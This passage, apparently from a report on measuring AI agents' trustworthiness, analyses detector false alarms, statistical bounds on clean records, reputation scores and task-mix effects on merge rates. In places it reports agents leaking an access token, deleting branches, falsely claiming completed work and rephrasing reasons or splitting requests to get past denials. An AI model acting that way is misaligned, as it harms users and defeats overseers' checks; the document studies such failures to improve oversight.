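| Compliance with a bad rule | The rules allow a refund for any parcel reported lost, and the agent refunds the same customer eleven times | Perfect compliance |

A blocked attempt does no harm, but it is evidence of what the agent would do if nothing stopped it. But a block can be wrong, for example if the shop moved a harmless settings file into a forbidden folder and forgot to tell the agent.

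Agents may often cause harm that no rule covers. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect. They found 4,367 and sorted the failures into 23 categories, including going beyond the request, acting without approval and falsely claiming to have done something. The posts show that users have many expectations they never wrote down. They can't be used to estimate how often these failures happen, because people post about what annoys them.

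The shop can record such cases separately and then write a rule. After that, the log will include violations it previously omitted, so the agent's record may get worse in the same month that the shop's protection improves.

A bad rule is harder to find because following it raises the compliance score. The shop also has to check the outcomes of permitted actions. In this example, the accountant would probably notice the problem before it showed up in the log.

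### A hundred false alarms

An agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are violations. The detector catches 90% of the violations (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the other actions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 violations | 9 | 1 |
| 9,990 permitted actions | about 100 | about 9,890 |

Only 9 of the roughly 109 flags in the log, or 8%, are real violations. Permitted actions are so much more common than violations that even a small error rate on them produces most of the flags.

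If the trust score subtracts points for every flag, it mostly measures false alarms. In general, with n actions, v violations, recall r and false-alarm rate a,

expected flags = r × v + a × (n − v).

An agent with no violations would have 100 flags, one with 10 would have 109, and one with 20 would have 118. The number of false alarms can easily vary by 10 in either direction by chance, so a month's count can't reliably distinguish these agents. If Microsoft's toolkit treated every flag as a violation, the agents with 10 and 20 violations would also exceed the 1% violation rate at which it restricts an agent.

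Real detectors can have far fewer false alarms. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised Anthropic's figures, the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions. At those rates, 10,000 actions with 10 violations among them would produce about 8 correct flags and 40 false ones, so five out of six flags would still be wrong.

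The best remedy is for a person to check the flags before they affect the trust score. Reading 48 or 109 flags is much less work than reading 10,000 actions, and it turns a noisy count into a list of confirmed violations. This check can't find violations that the detector never flagged.

### An empty log

A log with no violations may come from a good agent or a poor detector. If people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did in Hyrax's account, and an agent made ten independent dangerous attempts, the chance of an empty log would be

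(1 − 0.136)^10 ≈ 23%.

At the 5% that the testers managed late in a session, it would be 60%.

A detector's errors may not be independent, which can make an empty log even less informative. If a detector cannot recognise customer data in images, the log will stay empty however many screenshots of that data the agent leaks.

Recall depends heavily on which violations a test contains. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside stress test in which Anthropic's classifier missed 115 of 142 violations, or 81%. The testers had deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other in tasks such as cleaning up code branches or restarting services. Anthropic's 52 cases came from real use, so the two results don't contradict each other.

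Neither figure shows what recall an organisation should expect. The stress test was harder than ordinary work, and a language model helped label its results. Somebody had presumably already noticed Anthropic's cases, so its test probably left out violations that are hard for anyone to notice. Because the test had only 52 cases, the true miss rate even for violations like those in the test could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

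The stress test also shows that the share of correct flags is a bad measure of a detector, because it depends on how common violations are. In the stress test, 27 of 49 flags (55%) were correct, compared with about 17% in the calculation from Anthropic's own error rates, even though those error rates were much better. More than half of the actions in the stress test were violations, so even a weak detector was often right when it flagged something.

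Reducing false alarms usually lowers recall. Mittal and colleagues set the program that searched their posts to report only cases it was fairly sure of. When it reported a failure, it was right 95% of the time, but it found only 66% of the failures that people had identified. That setting is reasonable for collecting examples, but an agent's record built this way would leave out about a third of the violations, though it would contain few unfair accusations.

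### Credit for trying again

Sato's draft scores what an agent does after the system denies an action. If the agent revises its request and the system permits it, the agent's adaptability score rises. Stopping after the denial is neutral. Repeating the same request or retrying without acknowledging the denial lowers the score.

Sato's score rises when an agent follows a denied request with a permitted one, whether the agent corrected the request or got around the denial. For example, a travel agent's AI that is denied a customer's whole file could correct its request by asking only for the dates it needs. But it could also ask for the whole file again and change the stated reason from "convenience" to "visa check", or fetch the same data in five smaller requests that the rules happen to allow.

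The draft makes the second route easier because each denial explains which parts of the agent's reasoning would have to change for a different result. This helps an honest agent that forgot to give its reason, but it also shows any agent what to write, true or not, to get permission.

To tell these cases apart, a reviewer has to compare the denied request with the later one that was permitted. If the agent asked for less data or a smaller action the second time, it has probably adapted. If it asked for the same thing but gave a new reason, someone should check the reason. If it reached the same result by another path, the rule may have a gap, and the log should link the two actions instead of recording them as a separate failure and success.

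Sato's rules are also inconsistent about stopping after a denial. The table of signals treats it as neutral, but the draft defines adaptability as the share of denials followed by a successful retry, so stopping lowers the score. An agent that receives ten denials, retries successfully after six and stops after four would score 0.6. The table's rule is better for anyone who wants agents to accept denials.

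An agent that never receives a denial produces no evidence of adaptability, but promotion requires at least 20 sessions of evidence for every dimension. If the draft is read literally, an agent that always stayed within its limits could never be recommended for promotion.

### Successes that break procedure

An agent can break rules while completing a task. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined this in *Beyond Task Completion* using τ-bench, in which agents help simulated customers of an airline and an online retailer. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, which are older than today's leading models.

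Cao and colleagues applied six further checks to the runs that the benchmark counted as successes:

- The agent's actions followed the company's rules.
- Its statements about those rules were true.
- It had really done what it told the customer it had done.
- The prices, dates and other data it gave matched the company's records.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions or explained why it didn't.

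Between 27% and 78% of successful runs failed at least one check, depending on the model and the type of company. The effect on reliability was even larger. Each agent attempted every task four times, and the share of tasks on which it succeeded all four times ranged from 18% to 58%. This fell to between 2% and 24% when Cao and colleagues excluded the runs that failed a check. The ranking of the models also changed.

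Several of these failures would never appear in an ordinary violation log. For example, if an agent tells a customer that returns are free for 60 days when the limit is 30, it hasn't taken any forbidden action that the system could block.

GPT-5 did the checking, including on its own runs, and its false alarms affect these results too. If it wrongly failed good runs 5% of the time on each check, independently, then 1 − 0.95^6, or 26%, of faultless successes would fail at least one of the six checks. Four attempts involve 24 checks, so an agent that solved every task perfectly would keep only 0.95^24, or 29%, of its four-out-of-four successes. The 27% at the low end could therefore be largely false alarms. To produce the 78% at the high end, GPT-5 would have to wrongly fail good runs about 22% of the time on every check, which seems much less likely.

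Cao and colleagues analysed 131 of the cases by hand and found that each model failed in distinct ways. They also found faults in the benchmark, such as tasks that left out legitimate ways to reach the goal. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but it is fairly safe to say that agents can break many rules in tasks counted as successes.

### Completing the task within the rules

Separate counts of successes and violations can't show whether they happened in the same tasks. Two agents might each complete 80 of 100 tasks and break a rule in 20. If the first breaks rules only in tasks it fails and the second only in tasks it completes, the first completes 80 tasks without a violation and the second completes 60.

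The alternative is to count completions without a violation. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, extend this to tasks where a person has to step in. Their measure, TCR@k, is the task completion rate with at most k human interventions per task:

TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k interventions / all tasks.

Suppose the shop's refund agent receives 100 requests. It completes 60 without help, 15 with one approval, 10 with two or three, and 5 with more than three. It fails the other 10.

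| Interventions allowed per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 85% |
| No limit | 90% |

An agent that does nothing scores zero on this measure, and one that needs constant approval gets credit only when k is large. Unlike an ordinary completion rate, the gap between 60% and 90% shows how much of the agent's success depends on people.

Kolluri and colleagues developed the measure for a system that protects agents from planted instructions. The system labels data as trusted or untrusted and tracks what influenced each action. A person must approve any action that the system's rules can't clear, and the measure counts these interventions. Kolluri and colleagues also built an agent, Prudentia, that takes these rules into account when it plans. On one benchmark it completed up to 9% more tasks without help than an earlier design, and it reduced total interventions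 by a factor of up to 1.9.

No people took part in those tests. The researchers assumed that a person would approve every action that needed approval in a successful run, and tested under harmless conditions. They left failed runs out of the intervention total because a person would probably have stopped the agent when it kept trying without progress. An agent could therefore lower its total by failing the tasks that need the most help, so the total is useful only alongside the completion rate.

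The score also depends on how much each approval covers. In Kolluri and colleagues' example, an email lists ten things to do. A person can approve the whole email, which counts as one intervention, or approve each of the ten actions separately. Approving the whole email is less work and gives a better score, but the person has nine fewer chances to stop something.

TCR@k also inherits the errors of the rules and the detector. A violation that nobody notices counts as a clean completion, and so does an action that a bad rule allows.

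### Severity

All of these counts give every violation the same weight. In Baumann and colleagues' data, a version label in a workflow file counts as much as a line that lets strangers run commands on the server. Anthropic's internal log of agents' misbehaviour has the same range, including an agent that deleted remote code branches because it misread an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that tried to change the structure of a live database. Each would add one to a count, but some are harder to undo than others. A team may be able to restore a deleted branch from somebody's copy, but if it replaces a leaked token, it still can't be sure that nobody has used it.

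Ranking agents by number of violations alone can put them in the wrong order. An agent that saves temporary files in the wrong folder 30 times would rank below one that publishes the customer database once.

Serious cases may also be the most likely to be missing from the log. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to judge different kinds of failure, and the users considered the more severe ones harder to notice. These are opinions, not measured detection rates, and people who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than those who hadn't. If the users are right, a log with many trivial violations and no serious ones may partly reflect what the organisation's detectors miss.

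As with rollbacks, the shop should record how many people each confirmed violation could harm and whether anyone can undo it. It should grade a blocked attempt by what would have happened without the block. Otherwise a blocked attempt to delete the customer database would have a severity of zero, and the agent would look safer than one that left 30 files in the wrong folder.

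## How much a clean record can prove

Suppose the shop's detectors miss nothing, so an empty log means the agent did nothing wrong. The agent may still have been lucky. An agent that fails once in 100 actions on average has an 82% chance of completing 20 without a failure, so 20 clean actions aren't enough to distinguish it from one that fails once in 10,000.

### From no failures to a failure rate

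Let p be the probability that an action fails. Assume for now that p is the same for every action and that one result doesn't affect the next. The probability of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For all but the shortest records, this is close to 3/n.

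| Clean actions or sessions | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Sato's draft requires at least 20 sessions for each dimension, and AWS computes its score from 50 actions. Even if every session or action went well, the agent could plausibly fail in one session out of eight, or on one action out of twenty.

The same calculation, with more terms, applies to a record with a few failures. An agent with 39 of 40 proposals accepted has an acceptance rate of 97.5%, which passes the Cloud Security Alliance's 95% gate. But if its true rate were only 88.7%, it would still have a 5% chance of getting at most one rejection in 40. To show a true rate above 95%, the agent needs 59 acceptances out of 59, or 92 out of 93.

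"95% confidence" means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the agent is better than the bound. The difference matters when there are many candidates. If an operator tries 20 versions of a prompt for 20 sessions each, and every version fails in 13.9% of sessions, on average one version will have a clean record despite being no better than the others.

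Waiting for a good run has the same effect. An agent that fails on one action in 20 has a 7.7% chance of getting through its next 50 actions without a failure. But if a rule promotes it after any 50 clean actions in a row, it will be promoted after 240 actions on average, after failing about 12 times. The bound holds only if the organisation decides in advance which actions to count, or counts all of them.

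### Eight clean weeks

The Cloud Security Alliance's eight weeks at the Senior level amount to 40 working days without a critical incident. An agent that takes 20 actions a day completes 800 in that time, and its failure rate could still be as high as 0.37%. An agent that takes 5,000 actions a day completes 200,000, and its failure rate could still be as high as 0.0015%. The same eight weeks provide 250 times as much evidence about the second agent's actions.

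The two records are equally good, though, when measured in incidents per week. In both cases the bound multiplied by the number of actions is three, so neither record rules out an average of almost three critical incidents every eight weeks. But if a promotion increases the quiet agent's workload to 200 actions a day, its old record is compatible with an average of 30 critical incidents in the next eight weeks.

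### The Beta model

An upper bound describes the worst agent that could plausibly have produced the record. A trust score usually needs a best estimate instead, and a common way to get one comes from online marketplaces. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, estimate how a trader will behave from counts of good and bad feedback. For an agent, the calculation goes like this:

1. Before there are any results, treat every success rate q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This starting assumption is called the prior.
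2. After each success, multiply the weight of every possible q by q. After each failure, multiply it by 1 − q. A success therefore shifts weight towards high rates, and a failure shifts it towards low ones.
3. After r successes and s failures, the weight of q is proportional to q^r × (1 − q)^s. This curve is a Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1.
4. Take the average of the curve as the score: (r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

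The prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. An agent with seven successes and one failure therefore scores 8/10, or 0.8, although it succeeded 87.5% of the time. An agent with no history scores 0.5, and one success raises its score only to 0.67, not to 1.

The average doesn't show how much evidence there is. Seventy-nine successes and 19 failures also give 0.8. But there is a 5% chance that the true rate is below 57% with the short record, and below 73% with the long one. An organisation that stores only the 0.8 can't tell these agents apart, so it should keep the counts of both successes and failures.

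Under the same model, an agent with n successes and no failures has a (n + 1) / (n + m + 1) chance of succeeding on all of its next m actions. An agent with 50 clean actions has a 98% chance of succeeding on the next one, but the chance of getting through the next 50 is only about 50%, and for the next 1,000 it is 5%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derive the same rule for running time in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an observer who starts with no knowledge of a program sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another 1,000 without failing is 50%.

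A stronger prior gives a better score but makes it depend less on the agent's record. Suppose the operator starts with 99 imaginary successes and one imaginary failure. The expected failure rate is 1% before the agent has done anything, and 50 clean actions lower it to 0.67%. Two thirds of the evidence behind that figure is imaginary. That is acceptable only if the operator can justify the prior, for example with the records of very similar agents.

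Jøsang and Ismail also let important transactions count for more. But if the shop counted a successful database migration as 50 successes, one migration would give the agent the same score as 50 clean actions, although the shop had seen the agent succeed only once.

### What forgetting costs

Since behaviour can change, Jøsang and Ismail give older results less weight. Each time a new result arrives, they multiply the weight of all earlier ones by a forgetting factor λ. If λ is 1, all results count equally, and if it is 0, only the latest counts. When λ is below 1, the weights 1, λ, λ² and so on never add up to more than 1 / (1 − λ), which limits how much evidence the score can hold.

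With a λ of 0.98, that limit on the evidence is 50 results. An agent with 10,000 clean actions then has the same score as one with 50 clean actions and no forgetting, and its failure rate could still be 5.7%. A λ of 0.9, which matches the moving average in Microsoft's specification, would limit the evidence to ten results, and even a perfect record could not rule out a failure rate of 24%. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, λ has to be about 0.997.

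Fading old evidence suits behaviour that drifts. ElSalamouny (2009) notes that the basic Beta model assumes each party has a fixed probability of success, which is wrong for people whose habits change. But AI agents mostly change suddenly, when somebody replaces the model, the prompt or a tool. Fading discards good evidence between these changes, and just after one it keeps too much evidence about the old version. With a λ of 0.98, the old version still supplies half of the weight after the new one has taken 34 actions.

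### Which results survive an update

It would be better to log every change and decide which part of the record still applies. Safety engineers must make the same decision when they rely on a product's operating history. According to Zhao and colleagues, the standards IEC 61508, for safety-related electronic systems, and EN 50129, for railway signalling, both include statistical evaluation of operating history or "proven in use" arguments. Such an argument covers the same product in the same kind of use.

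Littlewood and Strigini explain why this restriction is necessary. Predicting a new product's reliability from old ones can go wrong because the sample is small or the new product differs from the old ones in some important way. For software, they add, nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two products are. The same applies to two versions of a language model. An agent with a new model may keep its name, account and score, but under the "proven in use" rule it has no record yet.

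Applying that rule strictly limits what a record can prove. If the model changes every month and the agent takes 20 actions on each of 22 working days, its record never exceeds 440 actions, and the upper bound on its failure rate never falls below 0.68%. An organisation might therefore want to give old results partial weight. For example, 800 old clean actions at a quarter weight, plus 99 new ones, would add up to the 299 that a 1% claim requires. However, the quarter weight is a guess that the record cannot confirm.

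Evidence about parts that the update didn't change is easier to keep. If the shop's gateway has correctly refused 3,000 forbidden requests, a new model makes those refusals less relevant only if it sends new kinds of request. Zhao and colleagues consider a similar argument for self-driving cars: if a simple, non-learning safety system prevents most accidents, the car's overall accident rate may stay roughly constant while the learning parts change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that uses safe operation before a change as evidence about the changed vehicle, assuming the change was an improvement.

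Running the old and new versions on the same tasks can test that assumption, but small differences are hard to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran coding agents repeatedly on the 500 tasks of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about 9 runs of the benchmark, and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36. A one-point loss can be serious because it would double the failure rate of an agent that used to fail 1% of the time.

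Suppose an engineer rewrites the instruction that made the agent leave tax out of Norwegian prices, then deletes the failure from its record because the cause is gone. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on the damage a bad fix could do. They recommend running the repaired program for a long time without a failure, so the shop should start its count of failure-free work at the repair.

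Later repairs also tend to improve reliability less, because testing reveals the frequent faults first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data on a command and control system, the mean time to failure grew by a factor of 3.6 between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time grew by a factor of almost 12. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

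### A hundred copies with one flaw

The bound assumes that results are independent. Suppose the shop runs 100 copies of an agent for 40 days without a failure. If it counts these as 4,000 independent agent-days, it can claim that a copy fails on less than 0.075% of days. But all the copies share one model, which may have a flaw that appears whenever the payment provider sends a garbled reply, which happens on one day in 100. All 100 copies would fail on such a day, but there is a 67% chance that none occurs in the 40. The shop has seen only 40 days of the payment provider's behaviour, however many copies were running, so the bound should be 7.2%.

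An agent's failures can cluster heavily on a few tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary computer programs. In one set-up, the agent got full credit in all five runs on 40 tasks, in four runs on 4 tasks, in one run on 1 task, and in none on the remaining 5. Those last five tasks accounted for 25 of its 33 failures. If every run had had the same independent chance of success, only about 25 tasks would have received full credit in all five runs.

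*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) puts a number on the clustering for Anthropic's Sonnet. Across 87 tasks with five runs each, the correlation between runs of the same task was 0.78. With k runs per task and a correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent runs:

total runs / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) = 435 / (1 + 4 × 0.78) ≈ 106.

Sonnet's 435 runs therefore provide about as much information about its average performance as single runs of 106 different tasks. Similarly, 200 library updates of the same kind may provide far less evidence about an agent than 200 different actions would.

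Even with a correlation of 0.78, luck can still affect results. Of the 24 tasks that Sonnet passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time. Other agents can be less consistent. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimisation problems, Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 18 of 32 easy tasks at least once in three runs, but only 7 in all three. Average scores can hide this inconsistency. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, the average hardly changed when tasks were repeated, because tasks that had gone well tended to go worse and tasks that had gone badly tended to go better.

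*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) considers three possible sources of such variation: randomness in the model or its surroundings, ambiguous instructions, and differences in how the agent plans. Knowing the source would help the shop choose a response, since more runs would average out randomness but an ambiguous instruction needs rewriting. Even an agent that always succeeds may take different actions each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures this variation separately, because it makes audits harder and changes how an agent can fail.

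Shared weaknesses also limit how much a second agent helps as a checker. Suppose the first agent errs on 1% of tasks and the checker misses an error on 1% of tasks. If these events were independent, a bad result would get through once in 10,000 tasks. Now suppose that 10% of tasks are hard, and that each agent fails on 9.1% of the hard ones and 0.1% of the easy ones. Each still fails on 1% of tasks overall, but both fail together on about one task in 1,200, even if their failures are otherwise independent. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in programs that separate teams wrote for the same job. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that neither experiments nor argument can justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low.

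### Harms too rare to test for

To show with 95% confidence that an agent deletes the customer database less than once in 100,000 actions, the shop needs about 300,000 actions without a deletion. At 20 actions per working day, that takes 60 years. At 5,000 a day it takes 60 working days, but a rate of one in 100,000 would then mean losing the database every 20 working days, so the shop would need to show a much lower rate. Whatever the workload, showing with the same confidence that a disaster happens less than once in ten years takes about 30 years without one.

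If agents' failures were independent, running 30 agents for a year would shorten the test. A year without a disaster would show that each agent causes fewer than one every ten years on average, but the 30 together could still cause nearly three a year.

Engineers have known about this problem in aircraft for decades. Butler and Finelli, writing at NASA in 1993, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for about 1.1 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies under test, the average wait would be 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that such a strict requirement is not absurd. At one failure per billion hours, a critical system would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

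*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

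It takes less driving to show a low rate of more common events. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show a rate no higher than that. In a mailing-list discussion of the report, Peter Bishop read a similar figure, one million miles, off its graph. Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* that the miles must cover the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers' miles.

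An organisation could similarly count blocked attempts to delete data instead of waiting for deletions. But this works only if the common event predicts the rare one. A self-driving car might have few small crashes and still kill more people than other cars if its rare mistakes happened at high speed. Zhao and colleagues reject safety claims extrapolated from how often human drivers take over, though they consider the trend in takeovers useful for planning.

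Fast simulation can partly solve this problem. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing even their billion-to-one requirement would take only 16 days if a system received one input a month in use and each test took a tenth of a second. They warn that slow systems usually take longer per test, and that someone also has to check each answer. Still, some agents resemble this case. Suppose the shop's agent migrates a database once a month and a simulated migration takes ten minutes. With 1,000 simulations running in parallel, 300,000 migrations would take about 50 hours. The result would apply to real migrations only to the extent that the simulation included the conditions that cause real disasters, in about the right proportions.

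### Adding evidence from elsewhere

So far we have considered only the agent's record. Zhao and colleagues reply to Kalra and Paddock that other evidence can count too. An engineer who has verified a car's emergency braking has some reason to trust the car before its first mile on a public road. Ordinary Bayesian statistics can include this evidence, but it requires a complete prior, which gives a weight to every possible failure rate. Few people can justify a complete prior, and when failures are rare or absent, the result depends heavily on the details of the prior that they made up.

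Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below some target ε. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. For a clean record of n actions, and a claim that the failure rate is at most p, where p is larger than ε, the guaranteed confidence is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

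Suppose a shop wants 95% confidence that its agent fails less than once in 1,000 actions, and has some prior confidence that the agent meets a stricter target of once in 10,000. The worst-case prior assumes that good agents fail exactly once in 10,000 actions and bad ones barely more than once in 1,000, because a clean record is least able to distinguish good agents from bad ones at those rates.

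| Prior confidence that the agent meets the target | Clean actions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

Without a prior, the earlier formula required 2,995. Strong prior confidence shortens the test by almost three quarters, while weak prior confidence makes it longer. Zhao and colleagues stress that the two kinds of 95% confidence mean different things, but people use both to make the same decisions.

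The method therefore needs a good reason for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems that passed the same checks later turned out to be as safe as claimed. Hardly anyone has such statistics for AI agents. A benchmark score can't justify the 90% either, because success on 90% of test tasks is no reason to believe that an agent fails only once per 10,000 actions. The 90% is easiest to justify for simple controls outside the model, such as a gateway that can't pass on a delete command, since engineers can verify these with conventional methods.

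The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate and independent results. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes the independence assumption by adding the probability that one failure follows another and the assessor's confidence that failures cluster.

The log also has to be detailed enough to distinguish kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad study a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions, including two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor couldn't tell how many dangers the monitor had missed. Salako and Muhammad find that coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously. A shop that logs only "failed" for both a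 refused refund and a leaked password has the same problem.

Littlewood and Strigini expected less from combining evidence. They thought that a good development process followed by a long clean test would justify only somewhat more confidence than either alone. The disagreement is mostly about how strong a prior anyone can defend. Both sides agree that some claims of extremely low failure rates can't be substantiated. Littlewood and Strigini therefore prefer systems that don't depend on such claims. They cite a guideline for British nuclear power under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record. Any further safety a plant needs must come from a separate mechanism. For the shop's database, that could be a backup the agent has no way to access.

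## Task mix and missing outcomes

The calculations for clean records mostly treated every action as equally likely to fail. But correcting a help page is easier than building a feature, so an agent's score depends partly on which tasks people give it. It also depends on which results anyone sees.

### Better at everything, worse overall

Suppose two agents each make 100 proposals to the online shop. Agent A mostly edits documentation, and agent B mostly builds features.

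| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Features accepted | 10 of 20 (50%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Everything accepted | 82 of 100 (82%) | 67 of 100 (67%) |

B is better at both kinds of work, but A's overall rate is 15 points higher because A does four times as much of the easier kind. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If the shop required 80% for promotion, it would promote the worse agent.

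The same thing can happen to one agent over time. If the shop runs out of documentation tasks in June and gives A the mix that B had, A's rate falls from 82% to 58%, although it does each kind of work as well as before.

The usual remedy is to apply each agent's rates to the same mix of tasks. If w is a task type's share of that mix and a is the agent's acceptance rate for the type, then

adjusted rate = sum of w × a over all task types.

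With half documentation and half features, A scores 70% and B scores 77.5%. B leads by 6 points with A's original mix and by 9 with B's, and no mix would put A ahead. If each agent were better at one kind of work, the ranking could depend on the mix, so the shop should use the mix it expects to have in future. If it only wants to know whether to let an agent edit documentation on its own, it doesn't need an average.

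### Merge rates by type of task

Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, analysed 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had opened by August 2025. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, published the counts and merge rates for each agent and task type in the same data. These figures are enough to calculate the last row of the table, which shows what each agent's merge rate would be if it had the task mix of the whole dataset.

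| Share merged | Codex | Cursor | Claude Code | Devin | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 92% | 74% | 75% | 71% | 61% |
| Features | 81% | 60% | 57% | 54% | 38% |
| Bug fixes | 82% | 68% | 57% | 43% | 42% |
| Tests | 84% | 62% | 50% | 50% | 37% |
| All types | 83% | 65% | 59% | 54% | 43% |
| All types, same mix | 83% | 65% | 59% | 53% | 43% |

Every agent did better on documentation than on features, so a reversal is possible. But adjusting for task mix changes almost nothing here, because the agents' mixes were fairly similar. Documentation made up between 7% and 13% of each agent's requests. Copilot had twice Codex's share of bug fixes, but it did slightly better on those than on features. Task mix therefore can't explain why projects merged 83% of Codex's requests and only 43% of Copilot's. Inside a company, where one team may use an agent only for documentation and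 another only for features, the mixes could easily differ enough to matter.

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) seems to overstate the effect of task type by calling it a dominant factor. Acceptance ranged from 84% for routine chores to 55% for performance work, but the gap between agents on bug fixes alone was wider, from 46% for Devin to 83% for Codex. In *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) trained a model to predict merges and then shuffled one kind of information at a time. Shuffling the task type lowered the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks merged pull requests above unmerged ones, by 0.005. Shuffling the repository's earlier activity lowered it by 0.071. They inferred task types from pull request titles, so the first figure may be too small, but the project clearly mattered more.

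Task mix may matter more when comparing one agent with its own past. Pinna and colleagues found that, between the early and late parts of their data, the share of Claude Code's requests that were for features rose by 18 points, while the share for documentation fell by 23. Projects accepted 92% of documentation work and 73% of feature work, so moving 18 points of the agent's work from documentation to features would lower its overall acceptance rate by about three and a half points even if the agent stayed the same. The sample had only 139 Claude Code requests, so these shifts are rough estimates.

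### Copilot and Devin trade places

The order of two agents can also depend on which of their requests a study counts.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) counted closed requests in popular Python projects. Pinna and colleagues also required a review or comment from someone other than the request's creator. The other two counts include open requests and treat them as not merged.

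| Count | Requests included | Copilot | Devin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | All, to August 2025 | 43% | 54% |
| Yu, Liu and Zhang | All, to October 2025 | 51% | 55% |
| Pinna and colleagues | Closed, with someone else's review or comment | 68% | 62% |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Closed, in Python projects | 69% | 38% |

Part of the reason is that Copilot had a notably larger share of requests still open, according to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), so excluding open requests raises its score more. The scores also depend on the period covered. When Pinna and colleagues used only the 11 weeks in which all five agents were active, Copilot and Devin both scored 68.0%.

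Requiring a review or comment has an even larger effect on Codex. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran found no review comments on 98% of its requests, and the stricter filters of Pinna and colleagues kept only 2,002 of 21,799. In that smaller set, Devin scored higher than Codex at writing tests, 65% to 60%, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the full set, Codex led 84% to 50%. The filtered figures are better evidence in one way, because somebody looked at the work. But people may comment mainly on requests that have problems, so the filter may select Codex's worst work.

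Some rejections happen before a pull request exists. LogicStar's *Agents in the Wild*, a company's live count of agents' pull requests, explains that Codex opens one only after a person has approved the work, while Copilot opens drafts without approval. If developers privately reject 30 of an agent's 100 results and projects merge 63 of the other 70, its merge rate is 90%. If the agent had opened all 100 as pull requests, the same work would have had a merge rate of 63%.

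### When nobody records the difficulty

Adjusting for task type works only if tasks of the same type are about equally hard. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran warn that they may not be. In the shop's example, B had 60% of its features accepted and A had 50%. Suppose we divide those features into small and large ones.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
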